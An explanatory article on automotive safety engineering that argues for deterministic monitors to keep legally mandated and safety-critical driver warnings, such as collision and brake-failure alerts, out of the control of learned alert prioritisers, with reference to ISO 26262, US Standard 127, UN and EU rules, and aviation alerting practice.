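# Keeping safety-critical vehicle warnings beyond the control of AI alert prioritisation

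## How a vehicle warns its driver, and where AI enters

A driver warning is a light, symbol, sound, spoken message or vibration that alerts the driver to a hazard in time to act on it. Cars and trucks now warn of many hazards, such as a vehicle braking ahead, a car in the blind spot, a drift out of the lane or a failing brake circuit. The same screens and loudspeakers also carry navigation prompts, phone calls and music, so warnings and other messages need an order of priority. From what makers have published, fixed rules set this order in production vehicles. Car makers and suppliers have also proposed a *learned prioritiser*, a model trained on data to select which alerts reach the driver and to set their order, timing and strength.

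Such a model will sometimes be wrong in ways its designers did not foresee. These errors are tolerable when it ranks a phone call, but much less so when it ranks a collision warning. One remedy from general safety engineering is a *deterministic monitor*, a separate component with fixed rules that gives the same output for the same inputs and state. The monitor ensures that certain warnings reach the driver whatever the model outputs, while the model still ranks everything else.

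### One alert, from radar to brake pedal

A car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway. The car ahead has slowed to 46 km/h, the navigation system has an exit to announce, and the driver's phone starts to ring.

The chain begins with sensing, in which radar and cameras measure what is in front of the car. Hazard detection then infers from those measurements that, for example, a vehicle is in the same lane 45 metres ahead and the gap is shrinking by 15 metres per second. At that rate, the car will hit the vehicle in three seconds. The warning decision compares this time with a threshold, and the trigger condition for a forward-collision warning is met once the time falls below it.

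Suppose a collision warning, a phone call and a navigation prompt all request the same loudspeaker and instrument panel at once. Engineers call the choice between them *arbitration*. Under a sensible rule, the system plays the collision warning immediately, holds the call back, and drops the navigation prompt or repeats it later. A learned prioritiser would handle this arbitration.

The next step is presentation, in which software, screen and amplifier turn the chosen alert into something the driver can see and hear. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US rule for light vehicles built from September 2029, defines the forward-collision warning as a sound and an image together. The sound must pulse 6 to 12 times a second at 800 Hz or higher and be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the cabin noise. The image is a steady red crash symbol close to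 the driver's line of sight.

The last step in the chain is the driver's response, which is slow. *Human Factors Design Guidance for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2016), a handbook for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, divides it into sensing the signal, perceiving what it means, selecting a response and moving the foot to the brake. A driver who expects the signal may need less than a second, but data from ordinary driving suggest 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, sometimes more for a distracted driver. The handbook gives no single standard value because the research does not support one.

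If the car ahead holds its speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking has used up 22.5 of the 45 metres and must then slow at 5 m/s², which is hard but feasible. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds has 7.5 metres left and would need to slow at 15 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. Any delay in issuing the warning inside the vehicle also reduces the distance left for braking.

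### Three jobs for AI

People who speak of "AI warnings" may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for safety.

A model may detect the hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks that find vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings in camera images as common in driver assistance. If such a network misses a pedestrian, the trigger condition is not met and there is no alert to rank. A monitor that protects the path from trigger to loudspeaker cannot correct a missed detection.

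A model may also estimate the driver's state. The production Volvo EX90 uses cameras to follow the driver's face and eyes, according to Volvo Cars' support pages. Signs of inattention trigger messages that can escalate to warnings and finally to an automatic stop in the lane. The estimate can also feed other alerts. *Systems and Methods for Prioritized Driver Alerts*, a 2017 European patent, combines the driver's gaze with the predicted routes of the vehicle and an obstacle to generate an alert.

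Alert prioritisation, the remaining job and the one at issue here, uses the output of detection and driver-state estimation to select what to present to the driver. *Systems and methods for information aggregation and event management in a vehicle* (Liu and Kim, 2022), a patent assigned to Toyota's North American engineering company, describes a reinforcement-learning agent, a model that learns from rewards for its past choices. For each event, the agent outputs either a number that stands for a display or loudspeaker, or −1, which means that the event is not shown or played to the driver.

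These jobs can overlap. SAVE-IT, a US research programme documented by the Volpe Center, used the driver's distraction, intentions and workload to adjust collision warnings. Suppose such a system estimates that the driver is attentive and therefore waits for a shorter time to collision before it warns. It has changed the trigger condition rather than withheld a triggered warning, but a driver it has misjudged still gets the warning late. A design that protects only what happens after the trigger would not prevent this, so the trigger thresholds of important warnings need the same protection.

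Alerts are worth filtering because some are *false alarms*, which report a hazard that isn't there, and others are *nuisance alerts*, which are correct but seem unnecessary to the driver. Automotive Fleet (2019) reported a J.D. Power survey in which many drivers found the alerts of some assistance systems so annoying that they switched the systems off. The heavy-truck design notes in NHTSA's *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety System* recommend managing and prioritising everything presented to the driver, and keeping sounds for the more urgent collision threats.

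### Four ways to defeat a warning

*Suppression* means withholding an alert even though its trigger condition is met. For example, a driver might get a collision alert every morning when passing a row of parked cars on the same bend, and ignore it. A model that learns from this behaviour may stop giving the alert there, even on a morning when a car has stopped in the lane.

The reward scheme that Liu and Kim describe makes the example more plausible. An event scores 1 if the driver looks straight at it on the display and 0 if the driver's gaze stays far from it. After a 0, the system may select a different type of event or a different display. But a driver who responds well to a collision warning looks at the road, so the warning could score poorly unless its symbol is in that line of sight.

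*Delay* means presenting the alert too late. For example, if the collision tone waits two seconds for the navigation voice to finish a sentence, the car has already covered 30 of the 45 metres and is one second from impact. Even with a half-second wait, the driver with the 1.5-second reaction must brake at 7.5 m/s² instead of 5. Designers therefore need a *warning deadline*, the longest time they allow between the trigger condition occurring and the system presenting the warning.

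*Weakening* means that the alert arrives on time but is less noticeable than designed. For example, a car set to "quiet cabin" because a child is asleep in the back might play the collision tone at half volume or replace it with a small amber icon.

*Masking* occurs when something else drowns out a correctly issued warning. For example, a phone can ring at full volume through the same loudspeakers as the collision tone, so the driver hears only the phone. Masking is easy to overlook in testing because the warning system's log would still show the correct warning at the correct time. To prevent this, the US rule requires sound unrelated to crash avoidance to go silent or drop to within 5 decibels of the cabin's background noise while the collision tone sounds.

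Withholding an alert is sometimes acceptable. Campbell and colleagues note that the international standard for lane-change warnings lets a system stay silent while the driver deliberately overtakes. Engineers wrote that exception down in advance, so anyone can review and test it, but nobody has a list of the exceptions a learned prioritiser acquires from its training data.

### The safety standards involved

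ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales: how severe the injury is likely to be (severity, S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause harm (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it is for the driver to avert the harm (controllability, C0 to C3).

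Together the ratings give an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), which sets how rigorously engineers must meet the resulting safety requirements. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D. Components take on the ASIL of the requirements they implement, but designers may split a requirement between redundant components at lower levels if those components are sufficiently independent.

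The class below ASIL A is *QM*, for "quality management". The standard sets no ASIL requirement for it, and a maker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise even when the hardware and software work as designed. A typical example is a detector that misses a pedestrian in glare. The standard also covers a prioritiser that ranks a phone call above a collision warning because its training data held thousands of calls and almost no collisions.

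ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. According to the scope text that the British standards body BSI publishes, it addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements, and focuses on machine learning. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that it supplements the other two standards rather than replacing them.

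### When a comfort feature becomes safety-related

A prioritiser that sorts only calls, messages and parking offers is a comfort feature. If it fails, the driver misses a call but nobody is hurt, so QM is a reasonable class for it. If the same software can also withhold collision warnings, wrongly withholding one has the same effect on the driver as a broken warning system.

The ASIL scale shows how large that step can be. If analysts rated a silenced collision warning S3 for a possibly fatal crash, E3 for a fairly common situation and C2 for a driver who can normally still react, the result would be ASIL B. These ratings are illustrative, and each maker has to justify its own. The rise from QM to ASIL B would come entirely from the software's power to silence the warning, and could happen without any change to its code.

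A QM rating does not rule out the need for further risk assessment. One could argue that a lost warning leaves the driver no worse off than in an older car without the system, because they have to watch the road anyway, and similar reasoning does lead to QM ratings. Abbaspour and colleagues give a worked example in which a hands-off driving feature wrongly becomes available on a road beside a motorway. Their functional-safety analysis gave QM because the driver is responsible for activating the feature safely. The SOTIF analysis of the same feature found severity S2 and controllability C2, and because both were above zero, the remaining risk needed its own assessment. The example does not measure real crashes, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit.

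The US test procedure for automatic emergency braking suggests that warnings still matter when a car can brake by itself. For a stationary vehicle ahead, tests without any braking by the driver go up to only 80 km/h. From there up to 100 km/h, the tester presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning begins, so the test relies on a driver noticing the warning and acting on it.

This leaves a maker with two options. It can develop the prioritiser to the integrity level of the most critical warning the prioritiser can silence, but that level is hard to demonstrate for a model whose behaviour comes from data. Or it can prevent the prioritiser from silencing certain warnings, in which case it must first decide which ones.

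A *mandatory warning* is one that a law or vehicle regulation requires under stated conditions. A *protected warning* is one that the learned prioritiser is not allowed to suppress, delay or weaken, whether because of the law or the maker's own safety analysis. Every mandatory warning should be protected, but a maker can protect others too. For instance, in the US tests with a vehicle ahead, the collision warning is not required while adaptive cruise control is engaged. A maker may well conclude that drivers need the warning even more when the car is controlling its speed, and protect it in that state too.

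### What exists today

Some in-car software already ranks notifications by fixed rules. Android's *Throttle and suppress notifications*, written for manufacturers that build their screens on Google's in-car platform, describes a queue in which each category of pop-up notification has a set priority. Notifications that wait too long expire, while calls and car emergencies both count as time-sensitive and can skip the queue. The queue does not handle collision warnings, but its grouping of phone calls with car emergencies shows why collision warnings and notifications should not share one scale of urgency.

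Learned prioritisation appears mainly in patents and research. Liu and Kim sort events into five levels, with an incoming collision at level 0 and phone calls and route changes at level 3, and exempt level 0 from their filter. But the learning agent then selects from the events that passed the filter and can output −1, so the exemption is incomplete. A Ford patent, *Systems and methods for prioritizing driver warnings in a vehicle* (Hawley, Lerner and colleagues, 2022), describes choosing between two warnings, such as one for tailgating and one for a car in the blind spot, sometimes using historical information. *Communication prioritization in vehicles with automated driver assistance* (Pandit, Rakshit and Kwatra) applies machine learning to the communications that arrive while a person is driving. A patent is not evidence that any car on the road uses the idea it claims.

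Research prototypes have mostly dealt with automated driving, where the task is to keep a passive driver ready to take over. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022) selects the form of a gentle advisory warning to suit what the driver is doing instead of driving, and reports encouraging results from a user study. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) uses optimisation to find the set of alerts that best balances nuisance to the driver, journey progress and risk for each combination of driver attentiveness, active alerts and speed. Giving no alert has zero nuisance by definition, so the case for a warning depends on how well the model estimates progress and risk.

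No manufacturer appears to have publicly described a production vehicle in which an independent monitor supervises a learned prioritiser. Anyone designing such a system has to draw on patents, research and general safety engineering practice.

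## Which warnings the law requires, and who may switch them off

A designer who wants to keep some warnings out of a learned prioritiser's control can start with those the law requires, which are spread across several sets of rules. In the United States, they are in the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA issues these standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Many other countries apply UN Regulations, under which an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The EU also applies many of the UN Regulations, and adds its General Safety Regulation, 2019/2144, and the detailed technical acts made under it.

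A "mandatory" warning is one the maker must provide. Whether the driver may turn it off varies from rule to rule. The entries below for US Standards 127 and 135 are current as of late 2026. The others give the main provisions of rules that regulators often amend, so a maker should check the current official text before relying on these entries.

| Warning and rule | Trigger and timing | Required form | May the driver switch it off? | Does it return at the next start? |
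|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake-failure telltale (US Standard 135) | A brake fault such as low fluid; stays lit while the fault lasts | Light in clear view of the driver | No | Yes, while the fault remains |
| Stability-control fault telltale (US Standard 126) | A fault in the system; stays lit while the fault lasts | Yellow light | No, though the maker may fit a switch for stability control itself | Yes, while the fault remains |
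| Seat-belt reminder (UN Regulation 16) | An unfastened belt; a second stage follows soon after the car sets off | Light first, then light and sound | Temporarily, if the maker allows it | Yes, after a longer stop |
| Collision warning (US Standard 127) | Imminent collision with a vehicle or pedestrian; no set lead time | Sound and red symbol | No switch solely for automatic braking | Yes, with an exception for some four-wheel-drive modes |
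| Collision warning (UN Regulation 152) | Imminent collision; normally at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking | Two of light, sound and vibration | Yes, if the maker fits a switch | Yes |
| Lane-departure warning (EU 2019/2144) | Car drifts over a lane marking; the limit is a distance, not a time | Light, sound or vibration, in set combinations | Yes, by a sequence of actions | Yes |
| Speed assistance (EU 2019/2144) | Car exceeds the speed limit it has detected | Feedback through the accelerator pedal, or another dedicated signal | Yes | Yes |
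| Distraction warning (EU 2019/2144) | Driver looks away from the road for too long; 3.5 seconds at higher speeds | Image, with sound or vibration | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover request (UN Regulation 157) | Automated lane keeping nears its limits; must intensify within 4 seconds | Image with sound or vibration, then stronger | No; the driver answers by taking control | Not applicable |

The European rules mostly let the driver switch a function off but require the car to switch it on again at the next start. The same applies to the drowsiness warning, which the General Safety Regulation also requires. For automatic braking and lane keeping, that regulation adds that the driver must be able to silence the audible warnings easily, without disabling anything else.

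UN Regulation 152 allows a warning to come as little as 0.8 seconds before the car brakes automatically. Most drivers take longer than that to react, so a warning this late doesn't let them brake before the car does. A maker that wants drivers to be able to act first must warn them earlier than the law requires.

The rules for the brake-failure telltale are being revised, mainly for vehicles without a driver. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would require the light to be visible from every seat in these vehicles. NHTSA (2026) later gave the public another 30 days to comment.

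### Where Standard 127 stands

NHTSA adopted Standard 127 in May 2024 and gave most makers until 1 September 2029 to comply. Carmakers petitioned for changes. The agency replied that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarifying the sound and position of the collision warning and refusing most other requests. It then postponed the effective date of those clarifications in a follow-up notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025).

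The carmakers' trade association also went to court, in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the following month and that the 2029 deadline stayed in place.

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed extending that deadline to September 2031 for most makers and September 2032 for small-volume makers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces the proposal, though its title presents the extension as final. One reason was that automatic braking in 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light in the agency's preliminary tests. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, quotes another reason from the notice, that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

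The trade association welcomed the move. It had called the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The road-safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

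Until NHTSA issues a final rule, the deadline remains September 2029. The requirements may also change. The proposal would add a procedure for checking that a car detects a braking-system malfunction and warns the driver, and NHTSA has asked for comments on core elements of the standard. A manufacturer planning a 2030 model would be unwise to base its list of protected warnings on the proposed later date.

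### What the standard fixes, and what it leaves to the maker

Standard 127 requires the collision warning system to work at speeds from just over 10 km/h up to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The crash symbol must lie wholly within a cone around the driver's line of sight, extending 18 degrees up or down and 10 degrees to either side.

The car must also mute or turn down other audio that could mask the collision warning. NHTSA explains that this includes spoken navigation and even an emergency weather broadcast on the radio, but not the noise of the heating fan. The agency looked at 15 models from 2016 to 2024 and found that 11 already muted other audio during the warning, one reduced it, and three appeared to do neither.

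The vehicle should mute music as soon as the warning begins. Most collision-warning sounds last only one or two seconds, so music that continues for the first half-second covers a quarter to a half of the warning.

The standard does not set a time at which the warning must begin. Carmakers had asked for a definition, pointing out that other test programmes specify a time to collision. NHTSA declined because it saw no safety need for a particular interval between the warning and automatic braking. This fits the standard's purpose, stated in the eCFR, of reducing harm from crashes in which drivers brake too little or not at all, because most of that reduction comes from automatic braking.

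This is a sizeable gap for a designer of alert prioritisation. If a learned prioritiser delayed the warning by a second, it would not breach any clause on warning time. Track tests in which a tester brakes after the warning might reveal the delay, but a car that brakes well by itself could still pass. The maker therefore has to set the warning deadline.

### Driver, maker and software

UN Regulation 152 permits a switch that lets drivers turn off automatic braking, but US Standard 127 forbids any control whose only purpose is to turn it off. Carmakers argued that drivers need such a switch on racetracks, off road, in parades and when a roof-mounted kayak interferes with the sensors. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system can detect a kayak and that a car built for public roads must meet the rules for public roads. It kept the ban despite Volkswagen's European data, which showed that drivers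 very seldom used the switch.

The ban has exceptions. A control may switch automatic braking off as a side effect, for example when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive. In most of these cases the system must switch back on when the driver next starts the car. Under the federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Automatic emergency braking*, a workshop may also fit police vehicles with a way to switch the system off temporarily.

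Operators of heavy trucks may also have to keep automatic braking and stability control on whenever the truck is in operation, under a proposal in NHTSA (2023). Land Line reports that a revised version was due in 2026.

NHTSA describes the ban as applying to the braking system. A maker should not assume that it also settles whether a driver may have a switch that turns off only the warning sound.

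All these provisions concern a button that a maker fits or a person presses. A learned prioritiser would act without being asked, and parts of Standard 127 look like permission for that. The standard lets the car deactivate automatic braking by itself when another system would interfere with the braking. After detecting a malfunction, the car may also reduce the function or shut it down, provided it lights a telltale. NHTSA adds in a footnote that makers may use algorithms to suppress automatic braking in certain circumstances, such as after a large steering movement or extra throttle.

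None of this permits withholding the warning. The first two provisions and the footnote concern braking, and the footnote still requires the system to avoid the collision in the prescribed tests. An engineer can also define the circumstances explicitly. A driver who swerves has shown that he has seen the obstacle, but a prediction that he has little interest in alerts is not evidence that he has seen it.

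Under UN Regulation 152, a manufacturer whose car deactivates automatic braking by itself, for instance while another vehicle is towing it, must give the approval testers a list of the situations and criteria for doing so. The braking system must reactivate as soon as the situation ends, and a light must show when the system is off. A learned prioritiser has no such list unless its makers use fixed rules to confine it to listed situations and criteria.

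NHTSA does not distinguish between learned models and hand-written rules when it deals with deactivation, malfunctions and the warning sound, so Standard 127 does not appear to address learned prioritisation. A maker could use such a model but would still have to certify that the warning appears as specified. UN and EU rules may address learned prioritisation, so a maker would have to check each one.

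A harder case is software that uses the driver's rights on his behalf. Suppose a driver switches speed assistance off every morning for a month, and the car begins to do it for him. Although the driver would probably welcome this, it would defeat the purpose of the EU regulation, which requires the function to come back on at each start so that every journey begins with it working. The safer reading is that only the driver may switch the function off, by a deliberate act each time.

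### The rule for aircraft

Aviation regulators have dealt with excess alerts for longer than road-vehicle regulators have. The US rule for crew alerts in large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1322, sorts alerts by urgency into warnings, cautions and advisories. A warning requires immediate awareness and action. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses.

The rule distinguishes acknowledging an alert from suppressing it. Pilots can normally acknowledge an alert each time it occurs and cancel its attention-getting part, such as a chime, which is harmless because they have noticed the alert. Suppression is for an alerting system that has failed and whose noise interferes with flying the aeroplane. The suppression control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could operate it by accident or out of habit, and the crew must see a clear and unmistakable indication while an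 alert is suppressed.

The rule also requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Aircraft therefore suppress some alerts automatically, such as those for minor faults during take-off. Engineers define these cases in advance for each phase of flight. The crew must be shown that an alert is suppressed when the alerting system has failed, but not in every predefined case, so an aircraft can sometimes withhold an alert without notifying the crew.

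A comparable rule for cars might require a visible indication whenever software withholds a protected warning whose trigger condition is met. With the model that has learned to skip the collision alert on a bend with parked cars, the panel would show "collision warning suppressed" there every morning. The driver would know that the protection was gone, and testers could look for the message. Many makers would probably drop the learned exception, since it would replace one unwanted alert with another.

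The rule would help less with a warning that arrives half a second late or at half volume. Such a warning has not been suppressed in the plain sense, and a driver three seconds from a crash cannot use a notice about the alerting system. Drivers also lack a pilot's training and have no colleague to read the message. An indication suits a lasting state, such as a function that is off for the whole journey. When a warning is needed within seconds, it is better to prevent its suppression than to announce it.

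Under EU law, drivers should be able to silence certain sounds easily, while the aviation rule makes suppression deliberately awkward. A car rule modelled on aviation would have to choose between these approaches, or let drivers silence the sounds easily but forbid software to do so.

### Drawing up the list of protected warnings

The procedure below combines these legal provisions with general safety engineering. It is not an official method, and a maker would adapt it to its own process.

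1. Choose the countries and model years, then collect every warning their rules require. For each, record the trigger, form, timing, permitted off switch and return at the next start. Include rules already adopted for later years. A proposal goes on a watch list until it becomes final.

2. Turn each duty into limits on what the prioritiser may do. For the US collision warning, the sound level and the muting of other audio come from Standard 127. The latest permitted start does not, so the safety team must supply a figure and justify it.

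3. Take every remaining alert through the hazard analysis. The team asks what could happen if the alert were missing, late, faint or masked. If the answer gives the alert an ASIL, or leaves a SOTIF risk that the maker cannot accept, it joins the list. This is where warnings that no law requires come in.

4. Add whatever the warning depends on, such as its trigger threshold, the amplifier setting and the stored record of what the driver has chosen.

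5. Write down each exception as a fixed condition, with the person or system allowed to invoke it. "The driver has switched off speed assistance since the last start" is such a condition. "The driver seems annoyed" is a guess by the model and cannot serve as one.

6. Decide by fixed rule what happens when two protected warnings compete. Being on the list means that the learned prioritiser has no say. It does not guarantee the loudspeaker at every moment.

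7. Give the list a version number and an owner, and review it whenever the law, the hazard analysis or the vehicle's software changes.

Speed assistance, for example, is included at step 1 because EU law requires it, and step 5 records that the driver may switch it off until the next start. The prioritiser may not alter it, even if the driver has switched it off every day for the last thirty days.

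### Disputed cases

Speed assistance is also the entry product teams are most likely to contest. A car that misreads a sign will warn a driver who is obeying the limit, and the driver's irritation may spread to more urgent warnings. The maker can correct this error in the sign recognition. Although there is some case for letting a learned model filter low-severity alerts like this one, a model that hid the false warnings would also hide correct ones on roads where the driver habitually speeds.

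The seat-belt reminder can sound at the same time as the collision warning. Carmakers asked whether the muting rule in Standard 127 covers seat-belt alarms, speed alerts and road-departure alerts. NHTSA left each maker to judge how much the sound helps a driver avoid a crash. A seat belt reduces injury but does not prevent the crash, so muting the reminder for a second or two seems the better reading of the rule. The fixed rules should control this muting and restore the reminder afterwards.

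Distraction warnings depend on an estimate of where the driver is looking, and a wrong estimate can keep the warning from triggering. The prioritiser may use the same estimate to decide how busy the driver is, so one error can affect both. Keeping the warning on the list of those the prioritiser cannot control protects it from errors in the prioritiser's use of the estimate. Using the estimate to trigger the warning still needs its own safety case.

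Standard 127 does not require blind-spot warnings in cars, so a maker could leave them to the AI prioritiser. Yet a driver who starts to change lanes beside an unseen motorcycle needs a warning as much as one approaching stopped traffic. Protecting every blind-spot alert would be excessive, since in dense traffic there is nearly always a vehicle alongside. A maker could instead protect only the alert that sounds when the driver signals or steers towards an occupied lane, and let the prioritiser adjust the others.

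## How alerts are ranked, by fixed rules and by learned models

After a vehicle maker has listed its protected warnings, it still has to rank every other alert. Engineers have ranked alerts with fixed scores for more than twenty years, and a learned model would do the ranking instead.

### Scoring alerts by hand

ISO's technical specification TS 16951 gives a procedure for ranking the messages a vehicle gives its driver. It uses two judgements, *criticality* (how serious the result would be if the driver missed the message) and *urgency* (how soon the driver must act on it). Later steps turn the scores into a priority order and evaluate the quality of the data behind it. J2395, a comparable practice from the engineering association SAE International, considers a message's relevance to safety, its relevance to operating the vehicle and the time frame for a response.

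Suppose three alerts arrive within the same second. The illustrative scores below run from 0 to 3, and either standard might give different values.

| Alert | Criticality | Urgency | Simple sum | Sum with criticality doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, three seconds to impact | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Slow puncture | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| "Take this exit now" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The collision warning ranks first under both scoring methods. The other two alerts tie in the simple sum, but the puncture alert ranks second when criticality counts double. Somebody has to choose that weight, and a reviewer who disagrees with it can find it in the design documents.

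Alerts need not be presented in order of importance. If there were no stopped car ahead, the system would do better to play the exit prompt before the puncture message, because five seconds later the prompt would be useless but the puncture message would be almost as useful as before.

### A fixed ranking in use

Owners install openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, on cars they already have. Neural networks help it to drive, but a hand-written table ranks its alerts. One published version of the code has six levels:

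| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| 5, highest | Risk of collision; take control immediately |
| 4 | Driver still distracted after earlier alerts |
| 3 | Driver distracted, second stage |
| 2 | Lane departure; car in the blind spot during a lane change |
| 1 | Camera malfunction; poor GPS reception |
| 0, lowest | Calibration in progress |

The code compares two alerts using only these numbers, so a collision warning outranks a lane-departure warning however far the car has drifted. The two examples at level 5 tie, so the code needs another rule to choose which one the driver gets.

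A table like this can still respond to events. When the driver looks away, openpilot begins with a silent message at level 2, adds a sound at level 3 and moves to level 4 if the driver keeps looking away. A request to take control can start at level 3 and jump to level 5 when less than half a second remains before the software disengages.

The code also delays some alerts. It waits one second before reporting invalid sensor data and five minutes before reporting poor GPS reception, and anyone can check both figures in the code.

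### Arbitration in two research programmes

AIDE, an EU-funded project of the 2000s, placed a component called the Interaction and Communication Assistant between a car's applications and its driver. An application such as the phone had to request use of the loudspeaker, and the assistant weighed the message's priority against estimates of the driver's state and the traffic situation. It could pass the message on, hold it back or move it to another channel. For example, it could hold a call that arrived at a busy junction until the car was through.

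This arrangement prevents two applications from giving the driver messages at the same time, but it makes every message depend on one component and its estimates. If the assistant wrongly estimates that the driver is busy, even a correct rule will hold the message back.

Test vehicles in the US Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) programme combined warnings for forward collisions, lane departures and unsafe lane changes. When two functions detected a threat at nearly the same time, an arbitration module chose which warning to give first. Such overlaps were rare in the field test, and the first warning was usually enough to get the driver's attention. These findings are reassuring for a fixed rule, but so few overlaps would leave a learned model with very few examples to train on.

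### Alert levels borrowed from aviation

Neither programme gave the industry a common scheme. In *Toward Integrated Automation Status and Alerting Display Management Systems for Vehicles*, Moertl, Shi and colleagues (2021) argue that cars need one because carmakers do not rank or harmonise alerts across their onboard systems. They adapt the aircraft rule that divides crew alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories so that it applies to drivers.

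A warning, as in an aircraft, requires the driver's immediate awareness and immediate action. A caution also requires immediate awareness but leaves the driver perhaps 5 or 15 seconds to act. An advisory, such as low fuel, can wait. Indications rank lowest and show a continuing state, such as the fuel level. Warnings should be rare and have a feature no other alert uses, such as the colour red. Moertl and colleagues suggest often giving a lower-level alert first, so the driver can respond in stages and with less stress.

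Under one proposal, cautions and advisories can adapt to the driver. A driver who has been watching the road as instructed could get a milder alert than one who has needed several reminders. Under the same proposal, warnings should not adapt at all, because the driver must recognise them at once.

That is close to the division between protected warnings and the rest, with two differences. First, the volume of a protected warning may have to vary, under a fixed formula, because a sound of constant volume is harder to hear in a noisy cabin. The US collision-warning rule sets the volume relative to the noise for this reason. Second, some cautions deserve protection too. A driver with five seconds to take over from an automated system could crash if a model had made the alert too mild. Moertl and colleagues present their scheme as a proposal for discussion and call for studies in simulators or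 real vehicles, including cases with nuisance alerts and missed alerts.

### What a learned prioritiser takes in

Context is hard to capture in a fixed table. A blind-spot alert matters more when the driver is about to change lanes, less when he has just looked in the mirror, and more again if the car he saw has since accelerated. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is a lot to score by hand. A learned model instead estimates an alert's priority from examples.

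One group of inputs describes the scene and what the driver has seen of it. In August 2026 the motoring press reported on a Honda patent application, which El Balad identifies as number 20260221030, for a system that compares the two. According to MotorBox's *Troppe informazioni distraggono, Honda brevetta l'ADAS che sceglie cosa segnalare*, the car would grade nearby vehicles by their position, movement and chance of crossing its path, then use a cabin camera to check where the driver has looked. If the driver has already glanced at a car in the blind spot, the system would stop reporting it and point out something the driver may have missed.

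None of the press accounts makes clear whether a trained model or a set of written rules would do this ranking. Autoblog.nl's *Zo laat Honda je auto eindelijk z'n bek houden* cautions that carmakers often patent ideas that never reach the market. The same caution applies to the other patents and applications discussed here.

A glance is weak evidence that the driver knows about a hazard. A motorcycle 40 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second will be alongside in four seconds. A driver who sees it in the mirror at that distance may reasonably judge the gap safe, then wait three seconds before changing lanes. A system that counted the motorcycle as "seen" would give no warning just as the motorcycle became dangerous. The system therefore has to discount a glance once it is old or the other vehicle's position has changed.

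Suppliers already promote systems that compare where the driver is looking with what is on the road. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Mobileye's driver-monitoring system checks whether the driver has noticed a pedestrian or cyclist. If so, the system can moderate its response, and if not, it can trigger an alert. Honda's *CI Driving Assistance Dashcam*, which can be retrofitted to various models, estimates the driver's line of sight and gives notice of overlooked risks. If a retrofitted device wrongly registers a hazard as seen, the car's own warnings still work, but the same error inside the car's warning system could leave the driver without a warning.

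The driver's workload is another input. University of Cambridge researchers worked with Jaguar Land Rover to measure it continuously, using road experiments, machine learning and Bayesian filtering, which revises an estimate as new data arrive. They wanted to predict when a driver can safely receive traffic alerts, calls or directions.

Ranking alerts by context does not always require a learned model. Kelkar's *Systems and methods for advanced vehicular alerts*, a Honda patent granted in August 2025, claims a vehicle that ranks messages by the date, the time and its location. A fixed rule could do the same, for instance by raising the priority of a message about a school when lessons end.

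### What it puts out, and what it learns from

A ranking system may output the order of alerts (as in the patent by Hawley and colleagues), the channel used to deliver them (as in Liu and Kim's patent), their timing or their intensity.

DRIVE's *Alerting System and Alerting Method* (2024), a patent application abstract, describes a system that notifies the driver when the risk of hitting something ahead falls within a set range. The system records whether the driver reacts and adjusts the timing and intensity of its alerts accordingly. Another DRIVE patent application, *Adaptive Alerting and Multimodal Conversational HMI for Assisted and Automated Driving Systems* (2025), describes a system that varies the duration and intensity of alerts, and checks a set of preconditions before it enters this adaptive mode. Such checks limit when alerts may adapt, but a designer also has to limit how much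 the alerts can change.

Training needs a signal that indicates which of the model's choices were good. People can provide it by labelling moments in a drive as suitable or unsuitable for a message, but labels are expensive to collect, so the systems described in patents tend to use the driver's behaviour instead.

Liu and Kim's reward for glances at the display is one example. Their agent bases each choice on the status of the event and the vehicle, and on the rewards from earlier events. In some versions they claim, the learned policy also influences how the system classifies events by importance and which ones it filters out, so even the sorting of collisions into the exempt top level depends partly on the model.

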